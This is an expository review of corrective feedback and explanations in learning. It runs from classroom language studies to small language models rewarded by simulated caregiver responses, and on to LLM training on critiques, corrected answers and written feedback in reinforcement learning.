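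Butler and colleagues ran two experiments in which students read passages and then answered short questions about the ideas in them. After each question they saw the correct answer, the correct answer with an explanation, or nothing. Two days later they took a test that contained some of the old questions and some new ones that required an inference from the same ideas. Students who had seen explanations did better on the new questions than those who had seen only correct answers, but no better on the old ones.

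The explanations gave students more to read as well as a reason, so part of the benefit may come from the extra information about the topic. This hardly matters to a teacher, since explanations are meant to provide that information. It matters more for a theory of learning, because researchers would need to separate the effect of a reason from that of an equally long but less relevant addition.

So explanations seem to help mainly with transfer to new cases. This fits the finding that elaborated feedback helps more with higher-order learning. It also fits the New Zealand experiment and Carroll's, in which a stated rule worked better than a recast mainly on words that the teacher had not corrected.

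An explanation helps more when the next case looks different from the corrected one and the learner would not otherwise see that the same rule applies. Writing a new text doesn't always involve such cases. Learners who have seen "a fox" corrected to "the fox" can treat "a dog" in the next picture the same way without being told why. This may be why the learners in Bitchener and Knoch's experiment gained nothing extra from explanations, even though they wrote new texts.

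Tests of language and of other subjects measure somewhat different things. A language test rarely repeats the exact sentence the teacher corrected, so students nearly always have to transfer what they learned, though often only to another sentence of the same pattern. A science test can repeat the same question or use a new one that shares only the principle. Explanations can show no advantage on the repeated question but an advantage on the new one, even when the students and the feedback are the same.

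Speed also matters, because a speaker who needs a minute to decide between "go" and "went" can't keep up with the conversation. A student who understands why salt melts ice can take a minute to work out what sugar will do, and the answer is just as good. Explanations in other subjects therefore show how well people can extend an idea when they have time to think, which is closer to the conditions for writing an essay than for speaking.

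## Small language models as stand-ins for children

Researchers can decide which correction a class of language learners gets, but they can't ask parents to stop recasting for three years to test the effect on a child's grammar. Parents also mix their responses, so a child who hears many recasts also hears plenty of questions and praise. Animals can't stand in for children because they don't learn language. For these reasons, Fourtassi (2026) uses an artificial learner in *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback*. Researchers train a small language model on speech that parents addressed to children, then reward its sentences according to how parents would probably respond to them. They can base the reward on one kind of response at a time and keep everything else the same.

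### From a parent's reply to a reward

In *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, Nikolaus and Fourtassi (2026) applied this design to clarification requests. In Fourtassi's example, a child says "Need some milk", the parent answers "Hm?", and the child says "I need some milk." The parent may not have understood, but if parents say "Hm?" more often after faulty sentences than after correct ones, the question is still evidence of an error. Models rewarded for avoiding such requests produced more grammatical sentences than models that had only learned from parents' speech, but did no better on tests of grammatical knowledge.

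Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, extended the comparison to four kinds of response. They first trained small models, built like OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, on what parents said in CHILDES, a large collection of transcribed conversations with children. The models learned from 0.1, 1 or 10 million words and had a vocabulary of at most 5,000.

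Liu and colleagues then used software to score each parent's response in the transcripts:

| Kind of response | How the software scored it |
|---|---|
| Reusing the child's sentence structure | Overlap between the word classes in the two sentences |
| Staying on the child's topic | Similarity in meaning between the two sentences |
| Warmth | Probability that the reply expresses approval, support or affection |
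| Showing whether the parent understood | Acknowledgments ("okay", "yeah") counted for the sentence, and clarification requests ("huh?") against it |

Each kind of response has its own reward model, a second program trained to read a child's sentence and predict the score of the parent's reply. The artificial learner is trained on these predictions instead of replies from real parents. When it produces a sentence, the reward model estimates the score a parent's reply would get, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring sentences more likely.

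To set an upper bound, Liu and colleagues also built an idealized reward from sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. Training with it improved both the sentences the models produced and their scores on grammar tests. Models this small can therefore learn grammar from a single number per sentence, provided the number closely reflects how grammatical the sentence is.

### Reusing the child's structure

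To see what each reward had changed, Liu and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 sentences at a time from the trained models and used a classifier to judge whether each was grammatical. The classifier was trained on human-labelled examples from conversations with children aged two to five. The table shows the estimated change in the probability that a sentence is grammatical, compared with the same models before any rewards. The estimates adjust for sentence length and made-up words.

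| Rewarded response | 1 million words | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing the child's structure | +0.077 | +0.060 |
| No clarification request | +0.050 | +0.031 |
| Acknowledgment | +0.017 | +0.017 |
| Warmth | −0.038 | −0.031 |
| Staying on the child's topic | −0.092 | −0.061 |

All of these changes are statistically significant except the two for acknowledgments. A second measure, based on grammar-correction software, gave broadly similar results. With only 0.1 million words, the models produced so many non-words and varied so much from run to run that the rewards could not be compared reliably.

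The largest gain came from responses that reuse the child's sentence pattern, which few people would call correction. When a child says "I want milk" and the parent asks "Do you want juice?", the parent reuses the child's pattern of pronoun, verb and noun. Liu and colleagues point out that parents, as competent speakers, are more likely to reuse a well-formed pattern. Reuse is therefore a sign that the child got the sentence right, even if the parent doesn't intend to teach.

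The gain from avoiding clarification requests is smaller, but it bears on whether "Pardon?" helps because it signals an error or because it makes the learner try again, which classroom experiments leave open. The models never got a second try at a sentence, so their improvement must have come from the signal alone. Trying again may still help a child, but the requests contain some usable information about grammar even without it.

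Models rewarded for warmth or for staying on topic became less grammatical. However, the warmth reward led to longer sentences, such as "i will put it over here if i put it in there", and the reward for staying on topic led to more content words than before. Earlier research had linked parents' staying on topic to growth in their children's vocabulary, so Liu and colleagues suggest that different responses support different parts of language learning. That is plausible, but they did not test whether the models had learned any new words.

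### How a recast can reward the error

Liu and colleagues had expected the topic reward to help, because a parent who understands a sentence can respond to it more closely. They suggest that reformulations undermined the reward. If a child says "he a lion" and the parent answers "Yes, he is a lion", the two sentences mean almost the same thing, so the child's faulty sentence gets a high score. A model trained on such scores may learn that "he a lion" is a good sentence. Liu and colleagues list "he a lion" among the faulty sentences from the models with the topic reward.

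The measure of structure treats the same exchange quite differently. It breaks each sentence into pairs of neighbouring word classes and calculates

$$\text{reuse}=\frac{|C\cap P|}{\max(|C|,|P|)}$$

where $C$ is the set of pairs in the child's sentence and $P$ the set in the parent's. "He a lion" contains pronoun–article and article–noun. "He is a lion" contains pronoun–verb, verb–article and article–noun. The sentences share one pair and the larger set has three, so the child's sentence scores 0.33. Had the child said "he is a lion" and the parent repeated it, the score would have been 1.

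A recast that restores a missing word therefore lowers the score for structure while barely affecting the score for topic. Fourtassi reports that at least 40% of children's errors leave out an obligatory element, so this could explain much of the gap between the two rewards, although Liu and colleagues didn't test this. The structure score can also miss errors. If a parent recasts "he go to school" as "he went to school", every word class may stay the same, and the child's sentence would then get the highest score despite the error.

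When a teacher in Montreal echoed a pupil's sentence, the pupil could listen for a changed word, but the models received only a score, which is nearly the same for a close reformulation and an exact repetition. A next experiment could score the two separately and count reformulations against the child's sentence.

### Better sentences without better test scores

None of the four rewards reliably improved the models' scores on two standard grammar tests, BLiMP and Zorro. Both consist of pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The dogs in the park are jumping" and "The dog in the park are jumping". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Zorro's vocabulary suits models trained on speech to children.

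A model can produce a larger share of grammatical sentences without learning any grammar. If it already handles sentences like "he is a turtle" well and questions badly, rewards can improve its output just by making it produce more of those sentences and fewer questions. Several of the grammatical examples that Liu and colleagues list for the structure reward follow this simple pattern: "he is a turtle", "you are a good boy", "i am a monkey". The same list includes "we are a good boy", which a model should not produce if it had learned what makes the other sentences correct.

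A learner can still learn as its output becomes less varied, though. The idealized reward produced the least varied vocabulary and still raised the test scores. Negative evidence is also supposed to make a learner give up faulty patterns, and giving them up necessarily makes its output less varied.

The tests may also miss what the models learned. Reinforcement learning acts only on sentences a model produces, so a model that never produces "The dog in the park are jumping" gets no feedback on it. Fourtassi also notes that neither test targets the omissions that are so common in children's speech. Liu and colleagues want new tests based on the errors that children and models actually make. The results show that some parental responses can push a learner towards grammatical sentences, but without such tests it remains unclear whether the learner acquires a rule.

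The scores for the idealized reward should also be read with some caution, because its reward model was trained on the same collections of sentence pairs that make up the tests. That gave it an advantage on those tests that no parent's response could have.

Other researchers have had no more success raising these scores through interaction. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. (A BabyLM is a model trained on about as much language as a child receives, usually at most 100 million words.) They then tried four ways of rewarding its replies, such as rewarding those that resembled the reply of a larger model playing a child. Its BLiMP score started at 56% (guessing would give 50%), and no reward changed it by as much as one point. Zorro scores fell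 slightly. Training the model instead to prefer children's real replies to random ones raised its score at picking the real reply from 64% to 68%, but did not help with grammar either.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews two objections to testing models with sentence pairs. First, people can judge a sentence without seeing a slightly different version beside it, so models have an easier task than people. Second, the probability a model assigns to a sentence depends largely on its meaning, so a model might choose the grammatical sentence for reasons unrelated to grammar. These objections suggest that the tests are too easy in some respects, which makes the lack of improvement harder to dismiss.

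### What a child hears and the model does not

The main limit of the design is that the model receives the parents' words only as a number. A child who says "he go" and hears "he went" gets the correct form when it is needed, whereas the model gets only a score, perhaps 0.8. A recast like this one loses almost everything that is supposed to make it useful. Of the common parental responses, "Hm?" loses the least, because it contains no correct form. The figures therefore rank parental responses by how well they indicate that a sentence was grammatical, and don't measure how much each one teaches a child who hears the words.

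The reward model is also far more consistent than a parent. It gives the same sentence the same score every time, and its training pushes that score towards the average response of all the parents in the data. A real parent may say "Hm?" to a perfect sentence because they misheard it. Gary Marcus objected that parents respond too inconsistently to teach grammar, but this setup largely doesn't test his objection, because the reward model removes much of the inconsistency before the learner gets the feedback. The learner also gets a great deal of feedback, up to about 6 million scored sentences over 6,000 rounds of 1,024, the most that Liu and colleagues allowed.

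The model receives less information than a child does. Liu and colleagues left out tone of voice, gestures and facial expressions, which can show a child what a parent has failed to understand. The model also doesn't speak much like a child. It learned from parents' speech, and before it received any rewards it produced sentences such as "you want to look at some more pictures?" The reward models had learned from responses to children's sentences, so they may score adult-sounding sentences less accurately.

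Bazin and colleagues raise a more general problem with comparing small models to children. Most of the models they review go through their training text three to ten times, whereas a child hears each conversation once. Researchers also disagree about what a realistic sample of a child's language would contain. One winning entry in the BabyLM Challenge, a contest for models trained on limited text, drew only about 10% of its training data from speech addressed to children. Liu and colleagues avoid this second problem by training only on what caregivers said.

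### Learners that get the teacher's words

An earlier simulation did let the learner see a teacher's sentences. Ma, Wang and Chai (2024), in *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, gave an untrained model the first five tokens (words or pieces of words) of a sentence and had it write the rest. A fully trained teacher model completed the same opening, and the learner trained on both versions. The reward depended on how advanced the text was for the learner's stage:

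$$r=\log\frac{\hat n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training steps so far, and $\hat n$ is the number at which a model normally starts producing text of that quality. Fluent text that usually appears after 5,000 steps earns a high reward at step 500 and a negative reward at step 50,000.

Ma and colleagues measured how many steps a model needed to get halfway from its worst to its best predictions of a set of common words. In one of their two bodies of text, the results were roughly as follows:

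| Training | Steps |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training only | 870 |
| With the learner's own attempts | 790 |
| With the teacher's versions | 400 |
| With both | 130 |

The learner's attempts helped little on their own but a lot when combined with the teacher's versions. By the end of training, however, the models with ordinary training had caught up in vocabulary. The teacher had also trained for 100,000 steps, ten times as many as the learners, so its sentences benefited from much more practice with the language. Its versions were closer to example answers than to corrections, because they continued the same opening regardless of what the learner had written. Ma and colleagues warn against applying the results to people.

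Castro-Garcia and Kordjamshidi (2025) tested feedback closer to a recast in *Modeling Language Learning in Corrective Feedback Interactions*. Their learner described scenes of two coloured shapes in a language of about 20 words. A program replied with a true description, and the learner trained on that reply. When the program corrected only errors and chose the true description nearest to the learner's own, the learner reached 90% accuracy within 500 exchanges. With randomly chosen true descriptions, it needed 2,500 to 3,000 exchanges. With full descriptions of both shapes, it had not reached 90% after 18,000 exchanges.

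Part of that advantage comes from easier sentences. Learners who got the nearest correction mostly kept to short descriptions and didn't learn to describe where the shapes were relative to each other. A short description such as "the small triangle" counts as accurate if the scene contains one, but learners who got full descriptions had to get the size, colour and shape of both objects right.

Correcting only errors also led to higher accuracy than answering every sentence. When the learner correctly described the star as being to the left of the circle, the program might answer that the circle was to the right of the star, and training on that answer made the learner less likely to produce its original, correct sentence. But learners that got an answer every time could describe a scene in more ways. The best of them produced 55% of the valid descriptions.

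Gains are harder to get with natural conversation. In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a large model rewrite a small model's turns in a dialogue, then trained the small model to prefer the rewritten versions. Its replies became more grammatical and coherent. Adapting the teacher's language to the learner's level added little, and models trained on fewer than 100 million words tended to repeat themselves or drift off topic.

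## Fine-tuning on corrected answers and on critiques

The simulated children learned from a score or from a better sentence that someone else supplied. A large language model can also read a critique, so developers who fine-tune one have to decide which part of a correction to train on.

A problem that Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, used for training makes the options concrete. The pressure of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind's speed. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds. What speed gives 32 pounds on 4 square feet? Suppose a model correctly works out that the cube of the speed is 2,048, then gives the speed as 12. A critic points out that 12 cubed is only 1,728. The right answer is about 12.7. Researchers have turned material like this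 into training text in three ways:

| Method | The model reads | The model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected answers | The question | "The cube is 2,048, so the speed is about 12.7." |
| Critiques | The question and "The cube is 2,048, so the speed is 12." | "Wrong. 12 cubed is 1,728, not 2,048." |
| Answers conditional on feedback | "Wrong. 12 cubed is 1,728, not 2,048." and the question | "The cube is 2,048, so the speed is 12." |

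Training raises the probability of the text in the right-hand column, one token at a time. The text in the middle column is there for the model to read, and in the basic version of each method the model doesn't learn to produce it. If $x$ is the question, $y$ the first answer, $c$ the critique, $y^*$ the corrected answer and $\pi$ the model, the three methods maximize

$$\log\pi(y^*\mid x),\qquad \log\pi(c\mid x,y),\qquad \log\pi(y\mid x,c).$$

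In the last row of the table, the model does learn to write the wrong answer. This makes sense when the model can also be asked for an answer that earns praise.

### Training on the corrected answer

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3, a model from 2020, to summarize Reddit posts. For each of 5,000 posts, a hired annotator described the most important shortcoming of a machine-written summary. An instruction-following version of GPT-3 was given the post, the summary and the critique, and wrote five new summaries. The researchers then asked the same model, in five different wordings, whether each new summary incorporated the feedback, and kept the summary with the highest average probability of "Yes". Finally, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on the posts and the kept summaries, without the critiques.

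A corrected answer used like this resembles a recast, except that the model never sees 12 and 12.7 side by side.

Human judges compared the trained models' summaries with summaries that people had written:

| Training text | Preferred to the human-written summary |
|---|---|
| None (the model that wrote the first summaries) | 22.5% |
| The uncorrected first summaries | 27.3% |
| Human-written summaries | 28.9% |
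| Corrected summaries | 31.3% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so corrected summaries could easily have beaten human-written ones by chance. Fine-tuning on the *uncorrected* summaries produced more than half of the total gain. Adding a second kind of feedback brought a larger improvement. When a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of summaries picked the best of 64 attempts, judges preferred the result to the human-written summary 50.8% of the time.

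Only 57.4% of the corrected summaries the model selected addressed the annotator's main point, compared with 30.8% of the summaries it revised without seeing a critique. The selection step was also weak. Judges preferred the model's pick to a random one 56% of the time, but they preferred the longest of the five 65% of the time.

In an earlier version from 2022, the researchers wrote the feedback themselves and kept the revision closest to it in meaning. This was a sensible test because their feedback often described what the summary should contain, but with the annotators' more varied critiques it did no better than picking at random. Training on a hundred of the researchers' critiques had been enough to beat the model that wrote the first summaries, but training on a hundred of the annotators' was not. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that the difference in feedback is a large part of the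 reason. If so, critiques that contained the right content taught more than critiques that mostly described a fault.

The method also depends on the reviser's ability. On a test that asked models to delete particular words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 got 38.5% exactly right and the next largest 8.2%. Models have improved greatly since then, but the reviser's ability still matters. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) reports that larger models improve their writing more than smaller ones do after identical critiques. It also reports that critiques from larger critics get higher ratings but don't reliably lead to better revisions. One remedy is to judge a critique by the revision it produces. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant to it.

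### Training the model to write the critique

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained models on critiques of answers, without corrected answers except where a critique happened to contain one. They took 50,000 questions and answers from WebInstruct, a collection from educational and quiz websites that is about two-thirds mathematics. Many of the answers were wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a short critique of each answer, ending in a verdict of right or wrong, and three models with about 7 billion weights each learned to write these critiques. In the tests, the models answered questions rather than write critiques.

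For comparison, the same models learned to imitate answers. These were either the original answers, answers that GPT-4o had approved, or answers that GPT-4o wrote itself. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, with the best of the three kinds of imitation in the middle:

| Model | Before | Best imitation | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3% | 24.0% | 27.5% |
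| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4% | 38.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 50.4% | 57.1% |

The advantage over imitation is 3.5 to 10.4 points. Critiques did at least as well as the best imitation on every benchmark for every model, and tied only on AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions. The researchers chose which checkpoint of each model to report by its score on 500 problems from MATH, one of the six benchmarks, so the MATH scores are probably a little high for all the methods.

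Training on the critiques took 8 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one specialized chip working for an hour). SimpleRL, which trained the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, took 1,152 GPU-hours. Their averages on five benchmarks were nearly the same, 50.9% for SimpleRL and 50.2% for critique training. The 8 GPU-hours exclude the computing GPT-4o needed to write the 50,000 critiques.

Wang, Yue and Chen then varied the recipe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

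| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's critiques | 57.1% |
| Critiques about as long as ordinary solutions | 55.2% |
| Critiques of the model's own answers | 55.1% |
| Critiques mixed with 50,000 good solutions | 54.8% |
| Critiques by the smaller GPT-4o-mini | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o's solutions, to imitate | 50.4% |

Length explains little of the advantage of training on critiques. The quality of the critic matters more, although training seems to work even when some critiques are wrong, since a check of 50 critiques written by GPT-4o found mistakes in about 20%. Training on GPT-4o-mini's critiques barely beat training on GPT-4o's solutions, but GPT-4o-mini is the weaker teacher. A fairer test would compare its critiques with its own solutions.

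In most of this training, the errors were not the learner's own, so it is closer to marking a classmate's homework than to being corrected. The training in the third row of the table comes nearest to correction, and the model learned slightly less from it than from other models' mistakes.

*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) adapts the method from mathematics to coding agents as a point of comparison. A teacher model sees whether each attempt succeeded, then writes four critiques of it.

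### One problem, and the model's own critiques

Wang, Nie and colleagues reduced the 50,000 questions to one, the sail problem. Ten openly available models wrote 100 solutions to it, seven commercial models criticized each solution, and the researchers kept 600 of the critiques. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these critiques for about 5 GPU-hours raised its score on six mathematics benchmarks from 27.3% to 42.2%. Training it on 600 correct solutions to the same problem lowered its score to 22.9%. Reinforcement learning on a single problem reached 40.2% but took more than 120 GPU-hours. Another team measured the untrained model more carefully and put its score at 32.2%, so the real gain from critiques may be nearer 10 points than 15.

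A problem about wind on a sail can't teach a model number theory, so the critiques must mostly have drawn out abilities the model already had. Wang, Nie and colleagues interpret the result the same way. Llama-3.2-3B gained much less, going from 17.5% to 21.7%. They also cite research showing that Qwen2.5-Math models improved even when their rewards were random or wrong, while Llama models did not. They raise this as a problem for reinforcement learning, but it also calls for caution about their own largest gains, which come from the Qwen2.5-Math models.

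Results on models that already reason well were mixed. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, looked at such a model, a 7-billion-weight Qwen that had learned to write long chains of reasoning from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They compared its own critiques with DeepSeek-R1's, using AIME 2024:

| Training text | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 16 tries |
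|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o's WebInstruct critiques | 44.8% | 80.0% |
| The model's own correct answers | 57.9% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1's correct answers | 59.2% | 86.7% |
| The model's own critiques | 60.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1's critiques | 60.2% | 90.0% |

The WebInstruct critiques that had worked well a year earlier made the model much worse here. Wang, Song and colleagues attribute this to the critiques being short, since the model had learned to reason at length.

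The model's own critiques were as good for average accuracy as those from the stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and the difference in the last column is one problem out of 30. DeepSeek-R1's critiques seemed to produce a better critic, though. When the trained models revised another model's answers, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 40.0% after training on DeepSeek-R1's critiques and to 33.3%, or two fewer problems, after training on the model's own.

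The model wrote its own critiques, but the researchers kept only those that agreed with the known answer, so an answer key provided part of what a teacher would. The critiques of wrong answers also gave the right answer, so the model was learning from explicit corrections, with reasons, that it had written itself.

### Why criticizing might help with answering

The simplest explanation is that a model learning to critique mathematics answers also practises solving problems, because a good critique involves a lot of mathematics. For example, a critic has to cube 12 to find the error in the sail problem. Wang, Nie and colleagues also told their critics to supply the correct solution whenever an answer was wrong.

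In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write brief general comments, such as "correct and clear" or "incoherent and incomplete". Its average on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. Learning to criticize therefore doesn't help unless the critiques contain some reasoning.

But practice in solving problems can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned less from GPT-4o's complete solutions than from its critiques. Part of the difference is probably that imitation makes a model worse at solving problems. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 85.4% of the school problems in the GSM8K benchmark. After imitating answers it solved between 59.5% and 77.4%, depending on whose answers they were, and after learning to write critiques it solved 88.8%. Imitating solutions changes how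 a model writes them, sometimes for the worse, while training on critiques may leave that skill mostly unchanged.

The third possibility, and the first a language teacher would think of, is that a critique contains negative evidence and a solution doesn't. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) offers some support from a different method, in which a teacher model rates each token of a student model's answer. The teacher shifted probability towards phrases that begin a self-correction when it had read a critique, but not when it had read the correct solution. The critique's quotation of the faulty passage located the error, and its stated reason carried the correction. In a related study by Wang, Song and colleagues, training on 1,000 critiques of wrong answers raised a model's average over four benchmarks from 58.5% to 60.8%, and adding critiques that confirmed right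 answers brought it to 61.7% at best. Most of the benefit seems to come from the critiques of wrong answers, though the study did not test training on the confirmations alone.

The training doesn't teach the model to check its own work reliably. Wang, Yue and Chen had their trained model criticize its answers and try again if it found a fault. Its score on MATH fell from 78.8% to 77.2% or 77.9%, depending on the procedure. The model missed real errors and rejected correct answers.

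### Asking for an answer that earns praise

Luo and colleagues put the critique in front of the question, between two special markers, and train the model to produce the answer that received that critique. They call the result a feedback-conditional policy. The training set includes both good and bad answers, so the model learns, for example, to match "wrong, 12 cubed is 1,728" with the answer 12 and "correct and clear" with the answer 12.7. After training, a user who wants a good answer puts praise in front of a new question.

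Formally, the method maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p(\cdot\mid x,y)}\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $p$ the critic. The best possible solution follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(y\mid x,c)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,p(c\mid x,y)$$

Suppose the untrained model answers 12 60% of the time and 12.7 the other 40%, and the critic praises 10% of the 12 answers and 90% of the 12.7 answers. Among praised answers, the share of 12.7 is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or about 86%. A perfectly trained model that reads praise before the question will therefore give the right answer, 12.7, about 86% of the time.

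In a second stage, the model answers new questions with praise placed before them. The critic comments on each answer, and the model trains on those comments. If the model wrongly answered 12 despite the praise in the prompt, it learns to connect 12 with criticism. This is training by trial and error, like reinforcement learning, but without a reward in the objective.

The model was Qwen2.5-7B, and the critic was OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. The critic also gave each answer a score, which Luo and colleagues used to train the same model by ordinary reinforcement learning:

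| Training | Mathematics (five benchmarks) | General reasoning (three benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Imitating correct answers only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Conditional on feedback, first stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| Best result with scalar rewards | 38.4% | 47.5% |
| Conditional on feedback, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

Verbal feedback did as well as scores, but no better. The method still relied partly on scores, because Luo and colleagues used them to choose which comments counted as praise, and in the first stage they kept one right and one wrong answer to each problem. GPT-5-nano also had the right answers, so its comments reliably indicated which answers were correct.

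The feedback clearly affected the model's answers. On one benchmark, the model solved 68.5% of problems when praise preceded them and 17.1% when harsh criticism did. Before training, it had solved 63.8%. When the feedback mentioned superfluous code, 74% of the model's answers contained code.

It is less clear how much the wording mattered. Comments in the style of an ordinary user, such as being satisfied with the final result, led to an average of 32.8%, compared with 35.3% for comments in the style of a professional reviewer. Remarks with hardly any detail were therefore enough to produce most of the improvement. A version that put only "right" or "wrong" before the question would show what the other words contribute. Praise for conciseness made the answers shorter with each round and the training unstable, until the researchers removed comments about length.

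### What remains of the critique

The methods differ in what they keep of a critique, and almost all the critiques came from machines:

| Study | What training keeps | Who wrote the critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Scheurer and colleagues | Whatever the reviser put into the new answer | People |
| Wang, Yue and Chen | Every word, as text to write | GPT-4o |
| Wang, Nie and colleagues | Every word, as text to write | Seven commercial models |
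| Wang, Song and colleagues | Every word, as text to write, with a corrected answer | The model itself or DeepSeek-R1 |
| Luo and colleagues | Every word, as text to read | GPT-5-nano |

The evidence for training on the text of critiques comes from machine critics, mostly on problems with a known answer. A person who writes "I got lost in the middle" gives a model much less mathematics to learn from than a GPT-4o critique does. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that such a remark would be of some use as input to the model, but that training the model to write such remarks could do real harm.

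Keeping the whole critique also keeps the critic's mistakes. The example critique that Wang, Nie and colleagues print from their training data is about the sail problem. In it, the critic calls the answer of 12 completely correct and checks it by calculating 1,728 × 4 / 256 as 32, when the result is 27. A model trained to write this critique learns the bad arithmetic along with the verdict, and one that reads it before the question learns that answers like 12 earn praise. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained to use critiques as input may come to follow wrong ones as readily as right ones. Discarding the critique doesn't help if the reviser accepted it, because the "corrected" answer is then still 12.

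## Reinforcement learning with written feedback

The methods in the last section mostly train a model on a fixed collection of critiques or corrected answers. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new answers as it improves, so a critic can comment on its current mistakes. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't use these comments because it trains the model only on scores. Song and colleagues developed two methods that use the comments to improve the model's first answer to a new task.

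### Two attempts and a critique

They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and used the much larger Qwen3-235B as the critic. Training repeats these steps:

1. The model reads a task and answers it.
2. The critic writes a critique of under 200 words, with concrete hints, that ends by calling the answer correct or incorrect.
3. The model reads the task, its first answer and the critique, then answers again.
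4. Both answers get a score, from software or from a judge model.

At test time, only the first step is used. For the second attempt, the model is instructed to write a fresh solution without mentioning the critique, because that solution is later used in training as an answer to the task alone.

In one task, the model had to find the shortest path through a grid with obstacles. Early in training, it wrongly answered that no path existed. The critic gave an explicit correction with an explanation, pointing out a move the model had missed and listing every cell on the way to the destination. The model then gave the right path.

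On a logic puzzle, the critic gave a self-repair prompt. It pointed out a circular argument and suggested looking for assumptions that lead to contradictions, but didn't give the solution. The model's second answer was right, but its written reasoning never tested an assumption for contradictions. A model trained on this answer would learn a correct conclusion with almost no argument to support it.

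### Why the first attempt lags behind

The simplest approach is to train on the sum of both attempts' scores. Song and colleagues did this with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model answers each task several times, and GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score to get that answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

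The table compares this with rewarding a single attempt and using no critiques. In Knights and Knaves, some characters always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the model has to work out which are which. MATH500 has 500 competition problems. The training problems for MATH500 came from a separate collection, DAPO.

| Task | Untrained, first attempt | One attempt rewarded | Both rewarded, first attempt | Both rewarded, second attempt |
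|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 63.6% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.6% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 69.2% |

When both attempts earn rewards, the critiques help only the second. First attempts also improve, but no more than they do without critiques.

If the second answer scores well, training makes the model more likely to produce it when given that critique, but not necessarily when given only the task. The first answer also gets credit for the second answer's score. If the model first writes that no path exists and then finds one with the critic's help, the summed score rewards the false statement because it led to a good second attempt.

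In most of these experiments, the exchange also ended as soon as the model answered correctly. The undiscounted sum of scores is then 1 whether the model succeeds on its first attempt or only after a critique, so the model has no incentive to get it right the first time. The algorithm can restore some of that incentive by discounting the second score.

The one large exception was a task called Binary Matrix, in which the model has to find each cell's distance from the nearest zero. Rewarding both attempts raised first-attempt accuracy to 95.0%, compared with 12.5% for rewarding only one. Perhaps a single procedure solves every such matrix, and a model that has learned it with critiques can use it without them.

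### Training the first attempt on the second

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In self-distillation, the same model is the teacher when its input includes the critique and the student when it does not.

Let $x_0$ be the task, $x_1$ the task together with the first answer and its critique, and $y_1$ the second answer. The aim is to raise the expected score of an answer given on seeing $x_0$ alone, but the second answers come from a model that has read $x_1$. Multiplying and dividing by the same probability connects the two:

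$$J=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x_0)\,R(x_0,y)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x_1)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x_0)}{\pi(y\mid x_1)}\,R(x_0,y)$$

The equation holds as long as the model could still give any of its possible first answers after reading the critique. Call the ratio of probabilities on the right $w(y)$. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the direction in which to change the weights is an average over second answers:

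$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[w(y_1)\,\big(R(x_0,y_1)-b\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_1\mid x_0)\Big]$$

The baseline $b$ is a number subtracted from each score. If $b$ doesn't depend on $y_1$, subtracting it doesn't change the expected direction, because the probabilities of all answers sum to 1 and so $\sum_y\pi(y\mid x_0)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x_0)=0$. A well-chosen baseline makes the estimate less noisy.

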